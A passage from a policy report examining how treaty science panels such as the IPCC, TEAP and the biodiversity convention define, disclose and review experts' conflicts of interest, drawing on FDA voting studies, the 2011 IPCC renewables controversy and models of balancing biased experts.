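| Advisory committee reports | 4 | 629 | 1.20 | 0.99–1.45 |
| Opinion pieces | 4 | 284 | 2.62 | 0.91–7.55 |
| Narrative reviews | 4 | 457 | 1.20 | 0.97–1.49 |
| All four types | | | 1.26 | 1.09–1.44 |

All four estimates are in the same direction, but each interval includes 1, which would mean no difference. Only the combined figure's interval clearly excludes 1, and Nejstgaard and colleagues decided to calculate that figure after planning the rest of the analysis. The row on advisory committees, which are the closest match to a treaty panel, suggests a modest association, though there may be none.

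*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) provides the best evidence on individual votes. The study covered 1,379 members of FDA drug committees, who cast 15,739 votes on 1,168 questions between 1997 and 2011. It compared how often members with and without financial ties voted for the sponsor, the company whose product was under review.

Compared with members without ties, members with ties only to the sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour. If members without ties would have supported the sponsor 60 per cent of the time, the figure for those with ties only to the sponsor would be about 69 per cent. Members who had served on advisory boards for the sponsor alone had an odds ratio of 4.97, which would mean about 88 per cent. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors had a ratio of 1.16, or about 64 per cent,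 a difference that could easily have been chance.

These figures are not quite enough to establish that ties to rival firms cancel out. The p-value published with the 1.16 for members with ties to several firms implies a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.8. That range includes 1.49, the figure for members with ties to one firm, so the two groups may have been equally favourable to the sponsor. Pham-Kanter drew the more cautious lesson that "not all ties are alike", as quoted by Relias Media, a medical publisher.

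Even if an expert's ties to competing companies cancel out on FDA committees, they may not on treaty panels. An FDA committee usually considers one company's drug, so a competitor may gain if it fails. A treaty can restrict every producer of a chemical at once, so an expert who consults for three of them has three ties that all favour a late phase-out. An expert with ties to both a producer and the maker of a substitute would be closer to the FDA case.

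How researchers measure conflicts of interest can reverse their apparent effect on votes. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* examined votes on FDA drug committees. Under the agency's own narrow measure, members with conflicts were slightly more likely to vote for approval, but under a broader measure they were significantly less likely to. The study found stronger evidence that votes depended on members' characteristics, such as their level of expertise.

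### Why an association does not prove capture

Companies do not choose their consultants at random. In a hypothetical group of 100 experts, half are optimistic about a company's new product and half are sceptical. The optimists vote for it 80 per cent of the time and the sceptics 40 per cent. The company hires 20 optimists and five sceptics as consultants, and nobody changes their mind as a result.

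On average, 18 of the 25 consultants (72 per cent) will vote for the product, as will 42 of the other 75 experts (56 per cent). This gives a relative risk of 1.29 and an odds ratio of 2.0, although the money has changed nobody's opinion. The relative risk is about the size of Nejstgaard and colleagues' combined result, and the odds ratio is larger than Pham-Kanter's figure for members with ties only to the sponsor.

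Firms may also hire the people who know most about a product. *Experts and Financial Ties (2016)* therefore uses a model of FDA committee voting to estimate each member's skill separately from the bias that goes with financial ties. The distinction matters because a well-informed vote for a good drug helps the public as well as the company. Comparing documents that deal with different products can also distort the results. Nejstgaard and colleagues found a risk of this kind of distortion in 15 of their 21 studies.

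Selection can still distort a panel's advice. In the example, a panel drawn only from the company's consultants would support the product 72 per cent of the time, against 60 per cent for all 100 experts. If the company had arranged those appointments, it would have shifted the panel's advice without changing any expert's opinion. Making the consultants give up their contracts would not change their votes, so the parties would have to appoint different people.

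Simple tallies of ties also count minor and serious ties equally. A small research grant ten years ago and a current seat on a company's advisory board would each add one to the count. Kraak (2023), in *Examining Conflicts of Interest for Professional Service*, criticises a study that listed the industry ties of 20 experts on an American dietary committee, arguing that such a list, taken out of context, does not let readers judge how serious the risk was.

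### Why finding no influence does not rule it out

Researchers can compare experts with and without ties only if they know which is which. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* examined 45 guidelines and found that only one included a conflict-of-interest statement. A search for undeclared ties found that 43 of the 45 had at least one author with a conflict. A study that relied on the guidelines' own statements would have put nearly all of these in the group without ties, and would have largely missed any effect of the ties.

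Past ties cause a similar problem, because a study of current conflicts would count a member with only past ties as independent. Hayes, in *Financial Conflicts of Interest at FDA Drug Advisory Committee Meetings*, cites an analysis of 385 meetings after changes in American law. Few voting members had current financial conflicts, but at 27 per cent of the meetings at least one had a past tie.

Comparing members also misses whatever affects all of them. If a company withholds a failed safety trial, members with and without ties will read the same favourable evidence and may vote the same way. The odds ratio would then be 1, even though the company had changed the advice. A question that favours one answer from the start can hide influence in the same way. If a member with a tie persuades colleagues, their votes will look more alike, so greater influence can produce a smaller measured difference.

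Official inquiries have different limitations. Investigators can read minutes and interview members, as they did in the review of the WHO's response to the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic, which found no evidence of wrongdoing. But they cannot easily reconstruct an unrecorded conversation, and members may sincerely deny an influence they never noticed.

Better evidence would come from tracing who proposed the members, what firms submitted, how the text changed between drafts and who asked for the changes. Comparing a panel's estimates with what industry later achieved also helps. Parson did this for the ozone panels and found that their estimates of feasible cuts were usually accurate or slightly cautious. Industry may still have influenced particular committees, but if it had controlled the panels and wanted to keep its chemicals, the estimates would have been much lower.

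## What counts as a conflict of interest

It is hard to prove, even years later, that a tie changed what an expert wrote. Panels have to decide about each expert before the work starts, so they ask the easier question of whether the person's circumstances could sway their judgment or appear to. Treaty bodies word this question differently, and small differences in wording affect which experts they regard as conflicted. The IPCC has left the fullest record of how it chose its wording and has applied it.

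### How the IPCC came to have a policy

After errors came to light in the IPCC's fourth assessment of climate science, people also began to question whether the organisation was impartial about climate policy. On 10 March 2010, UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon and the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of the world's science academies, to review how the IPCC worked. Critics had also attacked Pachauri for advising green energy companies and sitting on their boards. He replied that he had been cleared and had given away everything the companies paid him.

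The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010), a twelve-member committee's report from August 2010, judged the IPCC's assessments successful overall but called for a "rigorous conflict-of-interest policy", which the IPCC did not have. In a passage quoted by the climate scientist Curry (2011), the committee explained that it had not investigated the claims of conflicts of interest because they were outside its mandate. It wanted a policy because the IPCC presents expert judgments on matters of great public importance and needs the public to trust them, not because wrongdoing had been proven.

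A task group of the IPCC then compared the rules of other scientific bodies. Its background paper, *Task Group on Conflict of Interest Policy* (2011), explains that the group set aside the rules international organisations apply to their salaried officials because the IPCC's authors are volunteers and such strict rules might have put them off. The group borrowed most from the US National Academy of Sciences, as the InterAcademy Council had suggested. Some governments found the first draft too weak, and others too elaborate.

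The IPCC adopted its conflict-of-interest policy in Abu Dhabi in May 2011 and added procedures, a disclosure form and a review committee in Kampala that November. It amended the package in 2014, 2016 and 2024, but the wording of the definition has not changed since 2016.

### The definition, part by part

The policy the IPCC (2011) adopted defines a conflict of interest as any current professional, financial or other interest that could "significantly impair the individual's objectivity" in IPCC work or "create an unfair advantage for any person or organization".

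The word "could" means that nobody has to show an actual effect. Reviewers are not allowed to assess an expert's character or whether she could stay objective despite the conflict. Two experts with the same shareholding and the same job should therefore get the same answer, even if one is scrupulous and the other is not. This also makes a finding of conflict less of an accusation.

An unfair advantage can arise even if the expert's judgment is sound. Suppose an engineer sees an unpublished draft that favours one method of capturing carbon dioxide, and her employer buys up the necessary equipment before its rivals learn of the draft. Experts must state on the current form whether their IPCC work will give them access to proprietary information or a competitive advantage.

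The **reasonable-person test** applies at an earlier stage. A "potential" conflict exists if circumstances could lead a reasonable person to question an expert's objectivity or to wonder whether someone has gained an unfair advantage, whatever the expert or her critics believe. The expert must disclose a potential conflict, but it does not exclude her unless reviewers decide that an actual conflict exists.

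The policy leaves open how much this imaginary outsider knows. According to the task group's paper, the WHO pictured a "reasonable person on the street", who might distrust any chemist on a chemical company's payroll. Someone who knew that only three laboratories in the world had tested the chemical might be more forgiving. The US academies left appearances out of their definition, assuming that public confidence would follow if the work had integrity.

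The policy also contains a narrower test, in the paragraph that separates conflicts from strongly held views. Under this test, an expert has a conflict if she could "secure a direct and material gain" from an IPCC report's conclusions. Read strictly, this would cover very few people, because IPCC reports do not ban products or award contracts, so any profit usually depends on what governments do later. The gain must also be the expert's own, whereas the main definition extends to an unfair advantage for any organisation.

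The guidance on the form gives two tests for what experts should disclose. The first covers only interests that could impair objectivity or create an unfair advantage and could also bring the expert a direct and material gain. The second, in the next sentence, covers interests that could raise doubts in a reasonable person's mind, and it doesn't mention gain. Cautious experts will follow the second, broader test, but an expert reluctant to disclose an interest can cite the first if the interest offers no direct and material gain.

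Finally, the definition covers only current interests. The policy excludes past interests that have expired and "cannot reasonably affect current behavior". A consultancy that ended last month, with a good chance of renewal, may not qualify for that exclusion, but to count it, reviewers would have to treat the hope of renewal as a current interest. As the task group noted, the WHO had a simpler solution. It asked experts to disclose four years of employment and research funding.

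The IPCC policy excludes future interests because they are speculative. A pending application for a particular job counts, but the mere possibility of applying does not. The IPCC took this example from the US academies, whose version covers informal applications as well as formal ones. One practical reason to draw the line here is that almost any expert might one day work for industry. But an official who favoured a regulated company and joined it a year later would have had nothing to declare when she favoured it, unless she had already applied to work there.

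### How other treaties define it

The parties to the Montreal Protocol knew of the IPCC's policy when they wrote TEAP's guidelines in 2012, and the two texts treat past and future interests almost identically. But the guidelines, published by the Ozone Secretariat, define a conflict as any current interest that, in the opinion of a reasonable person, "does or appears to" significantly impair a member's objectivity or create an unfair advantage. The appearance of a conflict can therefore count as one at TEAP, whereas at the IPCC it only triggers disclosure and a review. TEAP's definition also does not require personal gain.

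Parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity use temporary expert groups on subjects such as genetically modified organisms. The convention's *Procedure for Avoiding or Managing Conflicts of Interest* applies to the experts in these groups but not to government representatives in the convention's other meetings. The procedure defines a conflict as any current circumstance or interest that could lead someone to reasonably believe that an expert's objectivity "may be in question", even if the suspected effect on their objectivity is not significant.

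| | IPCC | TEAP | Convention on Biological Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of objectivity | Interest could impair it significantly | Interest impairs it significantly, or appears to | Someone could reasonably believe it is in question |
| Personal gain | Must be direct and material, in one paragraph | Not in the definition | Not in the definition |
| Other people's interests | Those with whom the expert has a substantial business or relevant shared interest | Personal partner and dependants | Employer and nominating organisation, on the form |
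| Former jobs | Excluded once expired and without effect | Excluded once expired and without effect | Listed on the form as a possible interest |

The IPCC and TEAP differ on whose interests count besides the expert's own. If an expert's financially independent brother owns a refrigerant company, she should probably declare this to the IPCC, whose form gives adult children and siblings as examples of people with shared interests. TEAP's definition does not cover him, because he is neither her partner nor her dependant.

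Under the biodiversity procedure, working for a public university, research institute or government department is also not in itself a sign of a conflict, although the expert must declare the affiliation. This is sensible for a botanist at a state university, but it would be a poor guide for a researcher whose public institute licenses a patent on the technology under discussion. She would still have to declare her employer's financial interest on the form, though.

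In November 2024, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity's Cartagena Protocol on biosafety amended the convention's *Procedure for avoiding or managing conflicts of interest in expert groups* (2024) but did not change its definition of a conflict. The amended procedure requires experts to give their job title and promise to step back from relevant discussions or decisions if they are found to have a conflict. The parties also told the secretariat to inform each group of its members' significant interests, and to publish a summary of all declarations and of what it did about them. Parties to the convention made the same changes to the declaration form under the Nagoya Protocol on sharing the benefits of genetic resources.

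### Four difficult cases

A chemist who works for a firm selling the substitute has an interest to declare under all three sets of rules. This is true even though her employer's success would help the treaty, because the definitions are concerned with objectivity and unfair advantage. It is harder to decide which work the interest affects. She has an obvious conflict if the panel is deciding whether her company's propellant is ready for use in inhalers, but probably none if it is estimating stocks of a fire-fighting gas that her company neither makes nor sells a substitute for.

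Under the IPCC's gain test, an expert employed in the industry might argue that she has no conflict because her salary will be the same whatever the report concludes. That argument would carry less weight at TEAP, where a conflict exists if a reasonable person would see her judgment as impaired. Even so, TEAP expects its members to have different affiliations, and a dozen people from companies and trade associations sit on its medical and chemicals committee, so having a job in the industry evidently does not keep an expert off the panel.

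If a pensioner holds shares in the chemical company where she spent her career, the shares are a current interest. Her pension may not be one, since the IPCC lets experts leave out broadly diversified pension funds that they don't control. A pension that depended on the company's survival would not fit that exemption. The IPCC and TEAP would ignore her past career unless it could still reasonably affect her work. If she sold the shares before her appointment, she might have nothing to declare, even though her friendships and her view of the industry hadn't changed.

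The size of a shareholding is also a poor measure of what she stands to gain. An earlier version of the IPCC's form, reproduced in IPCC (2016), advised that financial interests under $10,000 would not normally be significant. If a favourable finding raised the share price of a large chemical group by 1 per cent, a holding of $80,000 would gain $800. If the finding doubled the share price of a small company with a single patented product, a holding of $8,000 would gain $8,000, yet only this smaller holding would fall below the guideline's threshold. The current form gives no figure, which avoids this mistake but leaves experts to guess what "significant" means.

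**A pending job application** is the example of a current interest that both the IPCC and TEAP use. A university toxicologist who has applied to an inhaler company has an interest to declare until the company rejects her, and if it hires her she acquires a new one. But a toxicologist who has privately decided to apply as soon as the panel reports has nothing to declare, although her incentive to please the company may be just as strong. TEAP's code of conduct goes a little further than the definition by forbidding members to take "improper advantage of their previous office" after they leave, but by then the panel has already used their advice.

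An academic who depends on a firm's equipment might receive no money from the firm. The IPCC's current form explicitly covers this case, requiring experts to declare premises, equipment, assistants and paid travel from interested companies as well as grants. TEAP's list of examples mentions paid research, fellowships and grants but not equipment. But the list is only illustrative, and a reasonable person might well doubt the objectivity of a scientist whose laboratory would have to close if the firm took its instruments back.

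The IPCC's narrower test requires that she could "secure" a gain. It is less clear that she meets it, since she fears a loss. Reviewers would need to know whether she could do the work elsewhere and whether the firm can withdraw the equipment at will. The firm has much less influence over her if it donated a spectrometer outright ten years ago than if it lends her one from year to year.

### Who applies the definition at the IPCC

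The IPCC's policy covers its elected leaders, the authors and review editors responsible for its reports, and the professional staff who support them. Contributing authors, who have no decisive role in the drafting, are exempt. Everyone the policy covers fills in a conflict-of-interest form before starting work and reports any changes each year.

Authors submit their forms to the leaders of the working group preparing their report. The task group preferred this because professional habits differ between fields, and people within a field can better judge them. A Conflict of Interest Committee reviews elected leaders and candidates for their posts. It consists of the elected members of the IPCC's Executive Committee, initially 13, and two legal experts appointed by UNEP and the World Meteorological Organization.

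The IPCC's leaders therefore mostly review one another. The task group had proposed that the heads of the two UN bodies consult outside organisations and then appoint a more independent committee of five experts in conflicts of interest. Governments disagreed about who should sit on the committee, and the IPCC settled on its own leaders, advised by a separate group of three outside experts.

The committee's working methods, which the IPCC (2012) adopted, require members to step aside from cases involving themselves or close associates. The lawyers have some leverage because the committee cannot meet without at least one of them. But anyone who disagrees with the committee's decision about them can ask only the Bureau, the wider body of elected leaders, to review it. Colleagues may understand better than outsiders which interests matter in their field, and they have their own reputations to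 protect, but they also have to keep working with the person they are judging.

The public can do little to check the results. TEAP publishes its members' declarations, but the IPCC keeps its forms and the records of its deliberations confidential and destroys them five years after the assessment cycle ends.

### How often the IPCC has found a conflict

The committee's published reports show very few problems. According to the IPCC's 2016 review of the policy, the committee examined the forms of all 45 elected leaders in March 2013 and found no conflict, although it asked one person for more information. Before the October 2015 elections, it received 87 forms from candidates. It resolved issues with a few of them before the vote and again reported no conflict. In the latest report (IPCC, 2026), the committee found no conflict among 46 leaders. It also found none in the working groups' annual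 reports on their own reviews.

These results are weaker evidence of independence than they look. In 2015, many candidates answered only "No" to the three questions on the form, and the committee had to use their CVs to judge whether that was right. Its chair and the secretariat wrote to governments and candidates asking for fuller answers. The IPCC has since replaced the three questions with a much longer form that has separate headings for employment, research support, investments and patents. The committee still found no conflicts in 2026, so a lack of detail on the forms is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

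One reason may be that only conflicts that can't be resolved make a candidate ineligible. A candidate who sells her shares or agrees to stay out of a discussion can pass the review. Governments, which choose the candidates, may also avoid people with obvious commercial ties. Without access to the forms, an outsider can't tell whether a panel has few conflicts or the committee rarely recognises them.

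The case that the 2016 review describes in most detail involved ties to a government rather than to industry. A working group co-chair also represented her government in the UN climate negotiations. The committee decided in 2014 that she had no conflict, but advised her to avoid negotiating on the topics she handled for the IPCC, to minimise the *perception* of one. Under TEAP's wording, the same facts would have been a conflict if a reasonable person would have seen her objectivity as impaired. Crippa and Bayer (2026) argue in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* that merely sharing a nationality with a government can bias what authors write. A test based on personal gain would not cover that tie.

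### When a conflict may stand

The IPCC allows an author with a conflict of interest that cannot be resolved to stay on in "exceptional circumstances", if the author makes a unique contribution and the committee decides that it can keep the conflict from harming the report. The committee must then publish the conflict and its reasons for accepting it. This exception does not apply to elected leaders.

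The task group hoped the exception would allow business representatives to keep taking part in the IPCC. The word "unique" does not suit that purpose well, since an oil company's engineer is rarely the only person who knows a subject. The task group had seen this difficulty in the US academies' rule, which requires that nobody with comparable qualifications be available, and remarked that proving this worldwide might be impossible.

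The Convention on Biological Diversity's procedure sets a lower bar. The Bureau may admit experts with potential conflicts when it would otherwise struggle to assemble the full range of expertise, even if no individual expert is irreplaceable. This condition is closer to the problem panels face. The Bureau must balance the experts' interests against one another, and information about the conflicts must be available to the group and, on request, to the public. The experts must promise to be objective or step aside.

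The IPCC's exception also gives reviewers an incentive to find no conflict in doubtful cases. Their reasoning stays confidential if they decide that an author has no conflict, or one that she can resolve, but the committee has to defend the decision in public if they accept a conflict that she can't resolve.

Reviewers may have to choose between an ordinary confidential review and the exception for any author from the fossil fuel industry. The Council of Canadians' *108 civil society groups raise industry conflict of interest alarms* describes a joint letter objecting to senior employees of ExxonMobil and Saudi Aramco helping to write the IPCC's special report on 1.5°C of warming. The policy does not ban oil company employees, and reviewers could have admitted them by either route, but only the exception would have required the committee to give the 108 groups its reasons.

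## Non-financial interests and intellectual bias

The 108 groups objected to authors whose employers sell oil. Other critics had earlier objected to an IPCC author who worked for Greenpeace, a campaign group that does not sell energy. Campaigners, government advisers and professors known for one idea can want a panel to reach a particular answer even if they would never profit from it. Panels have to decide whether to treat that wish as a conflict of interest or as an ordinary opinion.

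### Opinions and posts

The IPCC and TEAP both accept experts with strong opinions. In paragraph 12 of its policy, the IPCC calls a strongly held view "bias", which is not a conflict of interest if the expert believes she is right and does not stand to gain personally. Those who select authors should choose a team whose views and affiliations offset one another. Under paragraph 12 of TEAP's guidelines, published by the Ozone Secretariat, a strong opinion also does not create a conflict, and members' perspectives should be balanced "so far as possible".

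Experts have to declare some of the posts they hold. Paragraph 15 of the IPCC's policy requires them to disclose non-financial interests that are significant and relevant, such as senior editorial roles and seats on the boards of advocacy groups. A scientist who wants every coal plant closed therefore has to disclose a seat on the board of a group that campaigns for closure, but not the opinion itself. The IPCC's form also covers unpaid work for government agencies. TEAP's list of interests to disclose likewise includes unpaid positions in any organisation with a stake in the panel's subject.

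The IPCC's policy offers reviewers little guidance on how to classify an expert's declared board seat. It states only that such associations do not always amount to a conflict. Reviewers could find that the seat impairs the expert's objectivity, and treat it as a conflict under the main definition, or that the expert gains nothing from it, and treat it as bias.

The InterAcademy Council had suggested two further checks for which the policy has no rule. In a passage quoted by Curry, it advised the IPCC to consider how far authors would be reviewing their own work or their employer's, and to look for signs of a fixed position in their speeches, testimony and publications.

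### The case for a narrow definition

Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, argue that medical researchers use the term far too loosely. Every scientist has a discipline, beliefs, ambitions and rivals. If all of these are conflicts, everyone has several, and a payment from a drug company becomes one more entry on a long form. People may then conclude that conflicts are unavoidable and that nobody can do more than disclose them. Bero and Grundy propose three rules of thumb for telling a conflict from an ordinary interest:

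- The person could, at least in theory, get rid of it. She can sell her shares but cannot undo her training.
- It pushes her judgment in a predictable direction. A sponsor's money favours the sponsor, whereas a scientist can seek fame on either side of a dispute.
- Its influence can spread far beyond her. A company can pay for many studies and publicise the ones it likes.

A conflict of interest need not involve money. Someone judging a spouse's grant application also has one, although it rarely affects anything beyond that decision.

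Their best evidence that a wide definition can do harm is an analysis of cases in which members of FDA advisory committees had to step aside because of "intellectual conflicts of interest". Every case ended in a decision that favoured industry, and the agency had never excluded anyone for *supporting* a product. They also describe a Scottish lawsuit against a tobacco company on behalf of a lifelong smoker. The judge considered the company's well-paid experts less biased than the unpaid scientists on the other side, who had devoted their careers to the subject.

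Both examples show how easily people can turn a rule about convictions against a company's critics, but not that this is inevitable. The FDA could have applied its rule to enthusiasts as well as sceptics, and Bero and Grundy do not say how many cases the analysis covered.

One proposed alternative to excluding people for their beliefs is to ask panel members for a written statement of their background and views, choose members with contrasting opinions, and publish a summary of how the panel's make-up affected the result.

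### The case for a wider one

Several writers on medical ethics think this is too permissive. Rosenberg (2016), in *Get the Consent*, writes that non-financial conflicts are often unavoidable and "no less important" than financial ones. *Beyond Money*, an article about doctors who refuse on moral grounds to provide some treatments, argues that moral convictions may influence a professional more than money does, because her integrity and her standing among like-minded people depend on them. It also denies that personal benefit is what makes a conflict harmful.

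There is less empirical research on non-financial conflicts of interest than on financial ones. *Understanding “interests”*, a study that favours more attention to non-financial conflicts, acknowledges this gap but says the evidence is growing. The shortage of studies does not show that these conflicts have little effect, but for now it supports Bero and Grundy's priorities.

The wider definition is most persuasive when experts judge their own studies, a practice some clinical guideline panels limit. A doctor who ran a trial knows it better than anyone, but her reputation may suffer if the panel rates it poorly. Bero and Grundy list this among ordinary interests, and it fails their first test because she cannot undo the trial. But an interest she can't shed may distort her judgment as much as shares she could sell, and it is easy to predict which way she will lean. The panel would lose little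 by letting her explain the trial and leaving the rating to her colleagues.

Defenders of the narrow view can reply that in a small field, almost everyone qualified has written some of the evidence. The US National Academy of Sciences sensibly does not generally count reviewing one's own work as a conflict if that work is only part of a wider body of material. By that reasoning, a member who ran one of three trials needs closer scrutiny than one who wrote one of 164 papers.

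### Greenpeace and the 2011 renewable energy report

In May 2011, the IPCC released the summary of a special report on renewable energy. The press release began with the claim that renewables could meet "close to 80 percent" of the world's energy supply by mid-century with the right policies. The report reviewed 164 scenarios and examined four in depth. The figure came from the most optimistic of the four, in which renewables supplied 314 of 407 exajoules in 2050, or 77 percent. In the lowest, they supplied 15 percent of 749 exajoules.

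The high share depended partly on demand being low compared with the 2008 level of about 490 exajoules. If the world used 749 exajoules in 2050, the same 314 exajoules of renewable energy would meet only 42 per cent of demand.

The scenario first appeared in a Greenpeace report whose lead author was Sven Teske, Greenpeace International's renewable energy director. He was also one of nine lead authors of the IPCC chapter that assessed it. According to *ThinkProgress' IPCC criticized for making an accurate statement*, the German government had nominated him. *Climate Audit's IPCC WG3 and the Greenpeace Karaoke* (2011), a post on a blog critical of the IPCC, pointed out that Greenpeace had published the report jointly with the European Renewable Energy Council, an industry body, and that the IPCC's chair had written the preface.

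Some of the criticism was wrong. In *IPCC SRREN report reveals legitimate issues with the organisation's communications* (2011), Carbon Brief agreed that the press release had given one optimistic scenario too much prominence, but found no evidence that Teske or Greenpeace had influenced the release or the summary. The IPCC had cited a later version of the study from a peer-reviewed journal, not the campaign report. Another of the nine lead authors represented the Petroleum Corporation of Jamaica. Teske called it absurd to think that he, one of 120 contributors, could dictate a conclusion.

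The writer Mark Lynas asked the better question of whether Teske had been involved in choosing his own scenario as one of the four. *Climate Audit's Lynas' Questions* (2011) recorded that the IPCC had not answered by 18 June. A month later, Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the responsible working group, published a defence titled *Different views ensure IPCC balance*. He wrote that "the team, not any single author" had made the choice, and cited the US academies' rule. But Teske was on the team, so this does not settle whether he took part. The rule is also better suited to one study among 164 than to one of the four examined in depth.

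The IPCC had not yet put its new conflict-of-interest policy into effect, so nobody ruled on the case. Under the policy's gain test, Teske would probably have had no conflict, since nothing suggests that the chapter's conclusions would have earned him money. Kloor (2011) reported in *Climate Critics That Won't Muzzle Themselves* that Lynas objected that an ExxonMobil employee in the same position would have caused outrage. That employee could also pass the gain test if she received only a fixed salary.

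Bero and Grundy's narrow definition would excuse Teske's belief in renewable energy, but his job at Greenpeace fits their three tests fairly well: he could have left it, his employer's preference was easy to predict, and Greenpeace could publicise the result widely. Greenpeace's press release *New IPCC report reveals* (9 May 2011) quoted him both as its director and as a lead author of the IPCC's report. Bero and Grundy were writing mainly about commercial money, however, and might disagree with this reading.

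On the wider view of conflicts of interest, Teske's having written the study also counted against him, but the remedy is still open to debate. Curry would have let qualified people from Greenpeace and ExxonMobil review IPCC reports, or possibly contribute to them, but not serve as lead authors. Keeping Teske as an author but having his colleagues choose the four scenarios without him would have been sufficient and much less drastic.

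### An expert who advises a government

An engineer on TEAP might also advise her country's environment ministry, which wants more time to cut HFCs. TEAP's ban on current representatives of a party does not cover advisers, but she must disclose this role if she advises the government on significant issues in carrying out the Protocol or helps develop its policy positions for the parties' meetings.

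She could be helping to establish whether the position she wrote for the ministry is technically sound. This is a problem even though her opinions create no conflict and she may earn nothing from the panel's answer. *Conflicts of Interest in Nutrition* quotes the legal scholar Marc Rodwin's term for this kind of problem, "conflicting loyalties", which describes her situation better than the IPCC's test of direct and material gain.

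She would also meet Bero and Grundy's tests, because she could give up the advisory post, the ministry's preference is known, and its delegates can press other governments to adopt it. If the ministry had no view on the timetable and only asked her how compressors work, she would still need to disclose the post, but it would hardly create a conflict.

Under paragraph 17 of the IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy, people who help prepare a report should avoid approving, on behalf of a government, text they were directly involved in. Read literally, this would still let an author advise the delegate who approves her text. The conflict-of-interest committee went further in its advice to the co-chair who also negotiated for her government.

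### Why two opposed experts can be better than one

Panels can ask an expert to give up a post but not a belief, so they rely on balancing experts with different views. Krishna and Morgan, in *A model of expertise* (2001), examined when this works by adding a second expert to the model of biased advice and having the decision-maker consult the two in turn. In the model, consulting both always helps when they are biased in opposite directions, but never when they are biased in the same direction.

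In the earlier phase-out example, the shortest workable time is between 0 and 20 years. A producer's chemist and a substitute maker's engineer both know the true figure. The chemist wants one year more than that, and the engineer wants one year less. The chemist names a time first. The engineer can then accept it or name a shorter one, which the panel will believe only if it is at least two years shorter.

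If the true figure is 10 years and the chemist says so, the engineer has no reason to object. She would like 9, but the highest alternative the panel would believe from her is 8, which is just as far from 9. If he says 12, she can name 9 and get what she wants, which leaves him two years from his preferred figure of 11 instead of one. A small exaggeration also backfires, because if he says 10.5, she names 8.5. The chemist therefore does best by telling the truth.

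The arrangement fails when the true time is less than two years, because the engineer has no room to go two years lower. The chemist can then credibly say only "under two years", and the panel chooses one year. If each bias has size b on the scale from 0 to 1, all of the panel's expected loss comes from this bottom stretch of length 2b, and it equals (2b)³/12, or 2b³/3. The typical errors compare as follows:

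| Size of each expert's bias | One expert, or two who lean the same way | Two who lean opposite ways |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.5 years | 0.2 years |
| 2 years | 3.5 years | 0.5 years |
| 4 years | 4.9 years | 1.5 years |

Like those for a single expert, these figures depend on everyone settling on an informative pattern. Krishna and Morgan prove that the experts cannot reveal the truth in every case if each speaks only once, though they sometimes can in a longer debate that allows rebuttal.

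If the engineer also worked for a producer and wanted an extra year, she would have no reason to correct the chemist's modest exaggeration. Adding a third and fourth producer to a committee may therefore bring useful knowledge of other factories, but it will do little to discourage exaggeration by the first.

### When balance fails

The result depends on three conditions that a real panel may not meet. Both experts must know the facts, and an engineer who has never seen the producer's trials cannot tell whether 12 years is an exaggeration. The panel must know which way each expert leans. The two experts must also not strike a deal, which is hard to ensure on panels that write by consensus, because their members bargain over the text.

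Members with different interests balance each other only if they disagree about the question at hand. Greenpeace and the European Renewable Energy Council published a scenario together, so a panel that counted one as civil society and the other as industry might be less balanced than it appeared. Job titles and sectors are a poor guide to whether members disagree, and a panel would do better to ask which answer each member's employer would prefer.

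Balancing opinions on a panel does the most harm when a company has paid for one of them. Bero and Grundy describe how the tobacco industry spent decades funding research that supported its interests, suppressing research that did not, and promoting its own data to the press and policymakers. This distorted the published research on secondhand smoke as a whole. If a panel reserves a seat for "the other side", a company that has paid for that opinion can always supply someone to fill it.

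Suppose good evidence supports a five-year phase-out, but a company hires a consultant to say 15 years. A panel that averages the two figures would choose ten years, and the company could get an even longer phase-out by having him say 20. In Krishna and Morgan's model, the decision-maker uses each expert's known interest to test the other's answer rather than averaging the two. This works only if both experts know something about the truth, and the hired consultant may know only what his client wants.

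Edenhofer describes the IPCC's duty as reflecting the range of "scientifically credible views". This is a better standard than giving every side a seat. However, someone still has to decide which views are credible, and a majority can exclude a dissenter who is right. TEAP's reports must reflect minority views appropriately, which is a partial safeguard. It lets a sincere dissenter put her reasons on the record without requiring the panel to move its estimate halfway towards hers.

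The hired consultant has a financial conflict, and the panel should treat it as one rather than admit him as a "different perspective." When choosing a panel to review grant applications, Bero and Grundy would seek out contrasting opinions, but they would also require a chair with no financial conflicts and keep members with such conflicts to less than half of the panel.

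## Disclosure of interests

Panels ask experts to declare their interests because a panel cannot balance a producer's chemist against a rival's engineer, or cap the number of members with financial conflicts, without knowing what those interests are. The effect of a declaration depends largely on whether the secretariat, the expert's fellow members or the public reads it.

A secretariat that reads disclosure forms before appointing experts can reject them, keep them off a particular topic or ask them to give up a contract. If the forms are confidential, experts can also disclose details they would not want published, such as their exact fees. But the secretariat has usually approached these experts because it needs them, and if nobody else sees the forms, as with the IPCC's, nobody can challenge a lenient decision.

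Panel members can use a colleague's declaration to correct for her bias. In the model of biased advice, the panel limited the damage because it knew how much extra time the expert wanted. Members who know that a colleague consults for an inhaler company can question her more closely about inhalers. Only members can do this in a closed meeting, but they cannot reassure anyone outside it.

TEAP publishes its experts' disclosures, which lets outsiders check them. A journalist or a competitor may know about a contract that an expert left off her form, and governments can decide how much weight to give each expert's advice. But publication reduces experts' privacy and exposes them to more lobbying and abuse, and it does not by itself exclude anyone from a decision.

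For years the WHO collected declarations of interest from its influenza advisers but did not publish them. Withholding them did the WHO great harm during the 2009 H1N1 pandemic, although nobody produced evidence that the advisers' industry ties had affected its decisions.

### The 2004 guidelines

In 2004, the WHO issued guidelines on using vaccines and antiviral drugs in an influenza pandemic, which advised governments to consider making plans to secure a supply of antivirals. Fred Hayden of the University of Virginia wrote the part on antivirals. At the time, Roche, which makes the antiviral oseltamivir (Tamiflu), was paying him for lectures and consulting, according to CIDRAP News' *BMJ, European group criticize WHO pandemic actions* (2010).

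Two other authors had similar ties. Arnold Monto of the University of Michigan, who wrote an annex on vaccines, declared fees or research support from Roche, GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) and ViroPharma. Karl Nicholson of the University of Leicester, who wrote another annex, had received travel funding and honoraria from Roche and GSK.

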